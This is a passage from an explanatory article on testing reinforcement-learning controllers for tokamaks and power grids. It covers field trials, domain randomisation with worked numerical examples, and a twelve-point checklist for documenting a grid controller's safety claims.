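Plasma control is among the clearest successes. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a controller trained entirely in simulation had run a tokamak in Lausanne, adjusting 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma's position, current and shape close to their targets, and in one experiment it kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once.

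The researchers had good equations for the magnetic fields, and they discouraged the controller from entering conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable. They could also tolerate failures, because an experiment on this machine lasts only seconds and the operators can start another, whereas the operators of a national grid can't simply try again.

The evidence from power grids is weaker. In 2019, engineers installed a voltage controller trained by reinforcement learning in a control centre of the power company in China's Jiangsu province. Every five minutes, it read the state of the grid and proposed settings to keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. The main published results are calculations of how its proposals would have affected snapshots of the real grid. They show that the controller could handle real data, but they are closer to the results of a shadow-mode test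 than to a measurement of what its actions did.

After the hardware-in-the-loop tests, the team ran Sandia's controller at two sites in Lubbock, Texas: a wind-energy test facility and a small local grid that includes a data centre. They compared a full day with the controller on to a full day with it off. Voltage at the site typically runs about 5% above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target.

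This is a real transfer, but comparing two days cannot separate the controller's effect from a change in weather or demand. Suppose the daily average voltage on a 400 kV grid has a standard deviation of 2 kV. The difference between two single days then has a standard deviation of 2.8 kV, even if the controller does nothing. With 32 days with the controller and 32 without, in random order, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.5 kV, and an effect of 1 kV would be visible. Even a good average would not show that the controller is safe in a disturbance.

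For controllers that rearrange whole transmission grids, Marchesini and colleagues regard more realistic simulators as a necessary next step before deployment.

### Training over varied simulator settings

The tokamak researchers did not know every property of the plasma exactly, so they varied the uncertain ones from one simulated run to the next. Engineers call this domain randomisation. If $\theta$ stands for the simulator's settings, $q$ for the distribution from which the program draws them and $J(\pi,\theta)$ for the score of policy $\pi$, training looks for

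$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[J(\pi,\theta)\big].$$

The policy then has to work reasonably well across many slightly different grids and cannot rely on the peculiarities of one.

Varying the conditions in training helps only if the range includes conditions like the real ones. The earlier rule, which connects a 150 Mvar reactor above 420 kV and disconnects it below 412 kV, works well at the usual grid reactance of 16 ohms. If training varies the reactance between 12 and 20 ohms, the reactor never lowers the voltage by more than 7.5 kV, which is less than the 8 kV between the two thresholds. If a line then trips on the real grid and the reactance rises to 24 ohms, the reactor lowers the voltage from 420.5 kV to 411.5 kV. The controller disconnects it, the voltage returns to 420.5 kV, and the cycle repeats.

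A wider range would include this failure, but training may still accept it. Suppose that 1% of the simulated grids have such a high reactance. A policy with narrow voltage limits scores 2 points more than a cautious one on the other 99%, and 100 points less on the 1%. Its average is higher by

$$0.99\times 2 - 0.01\times 100 = 0.98,$$

so training prefers it. Engineers can give the worst cases more weight, but the controller may then become too cautious on ordinary days. They should also test it with settings that it did not meet in training.

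Varying the simulator's settings, however widely, cannot make up for a device that the simulator leaves out or for simulated people who, unlike real people, do not adapt.

### What a safety claim should document

Stewart and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to test AI for safe use on a grid in every situation. Until there is one, a reviewer can ask for a file that contains the following:

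1. The exact claim, with its failure rate, confidence level and operating conditions, and the decision that depends on it.
2. The versions of the controller, its training program, the simulator and the settings files, so that another engineer can repeat the tests.
3. A list of the parts of the grid that learn or adapt, including people, and how the simulator represents their responses.
4. The verification results, the recorded events used for tuning and for validation, the tolerances with the date someone set them, and every claimed condition outside the domain of validation.
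5. The share of important equipment settings that someone has read from the equipment itself, and when.
6. The disturbances that the failure search could cause, their assumed probabilities, the number of runs, the planted faults it missed and all known failure modes, including those no controller could prevent.
7. The results of doing nothing and of the best simple rule on the same test days, with failures counted separately from performance.
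8. How engineers chose the paired trials, all four counts of outcomes, and the corrected failure rate with its confidence interval.
9. The stopping rule for each stage, every occasion on which it stopped the process, and what changed afterwards.
10. The limits enforced outside the controller, the fallback rule, who can switch the controller off, and the date of the last test of each.
11. The monitoring plan after deployment: which predictions the company compares with measurements, how large an error raises an alarm, who responds and how quickly. The plan should also cover missing data, slow responses and actions that the limits blocked.
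12. The events that require new validation, and which tests each one repeats. These should include retraining or a software update, changed relay or inverter settings, a new line, power station or data centre nearby, another automatic controller on the same grid, operation outside the domain of validation, and any trip that nobody can explain.
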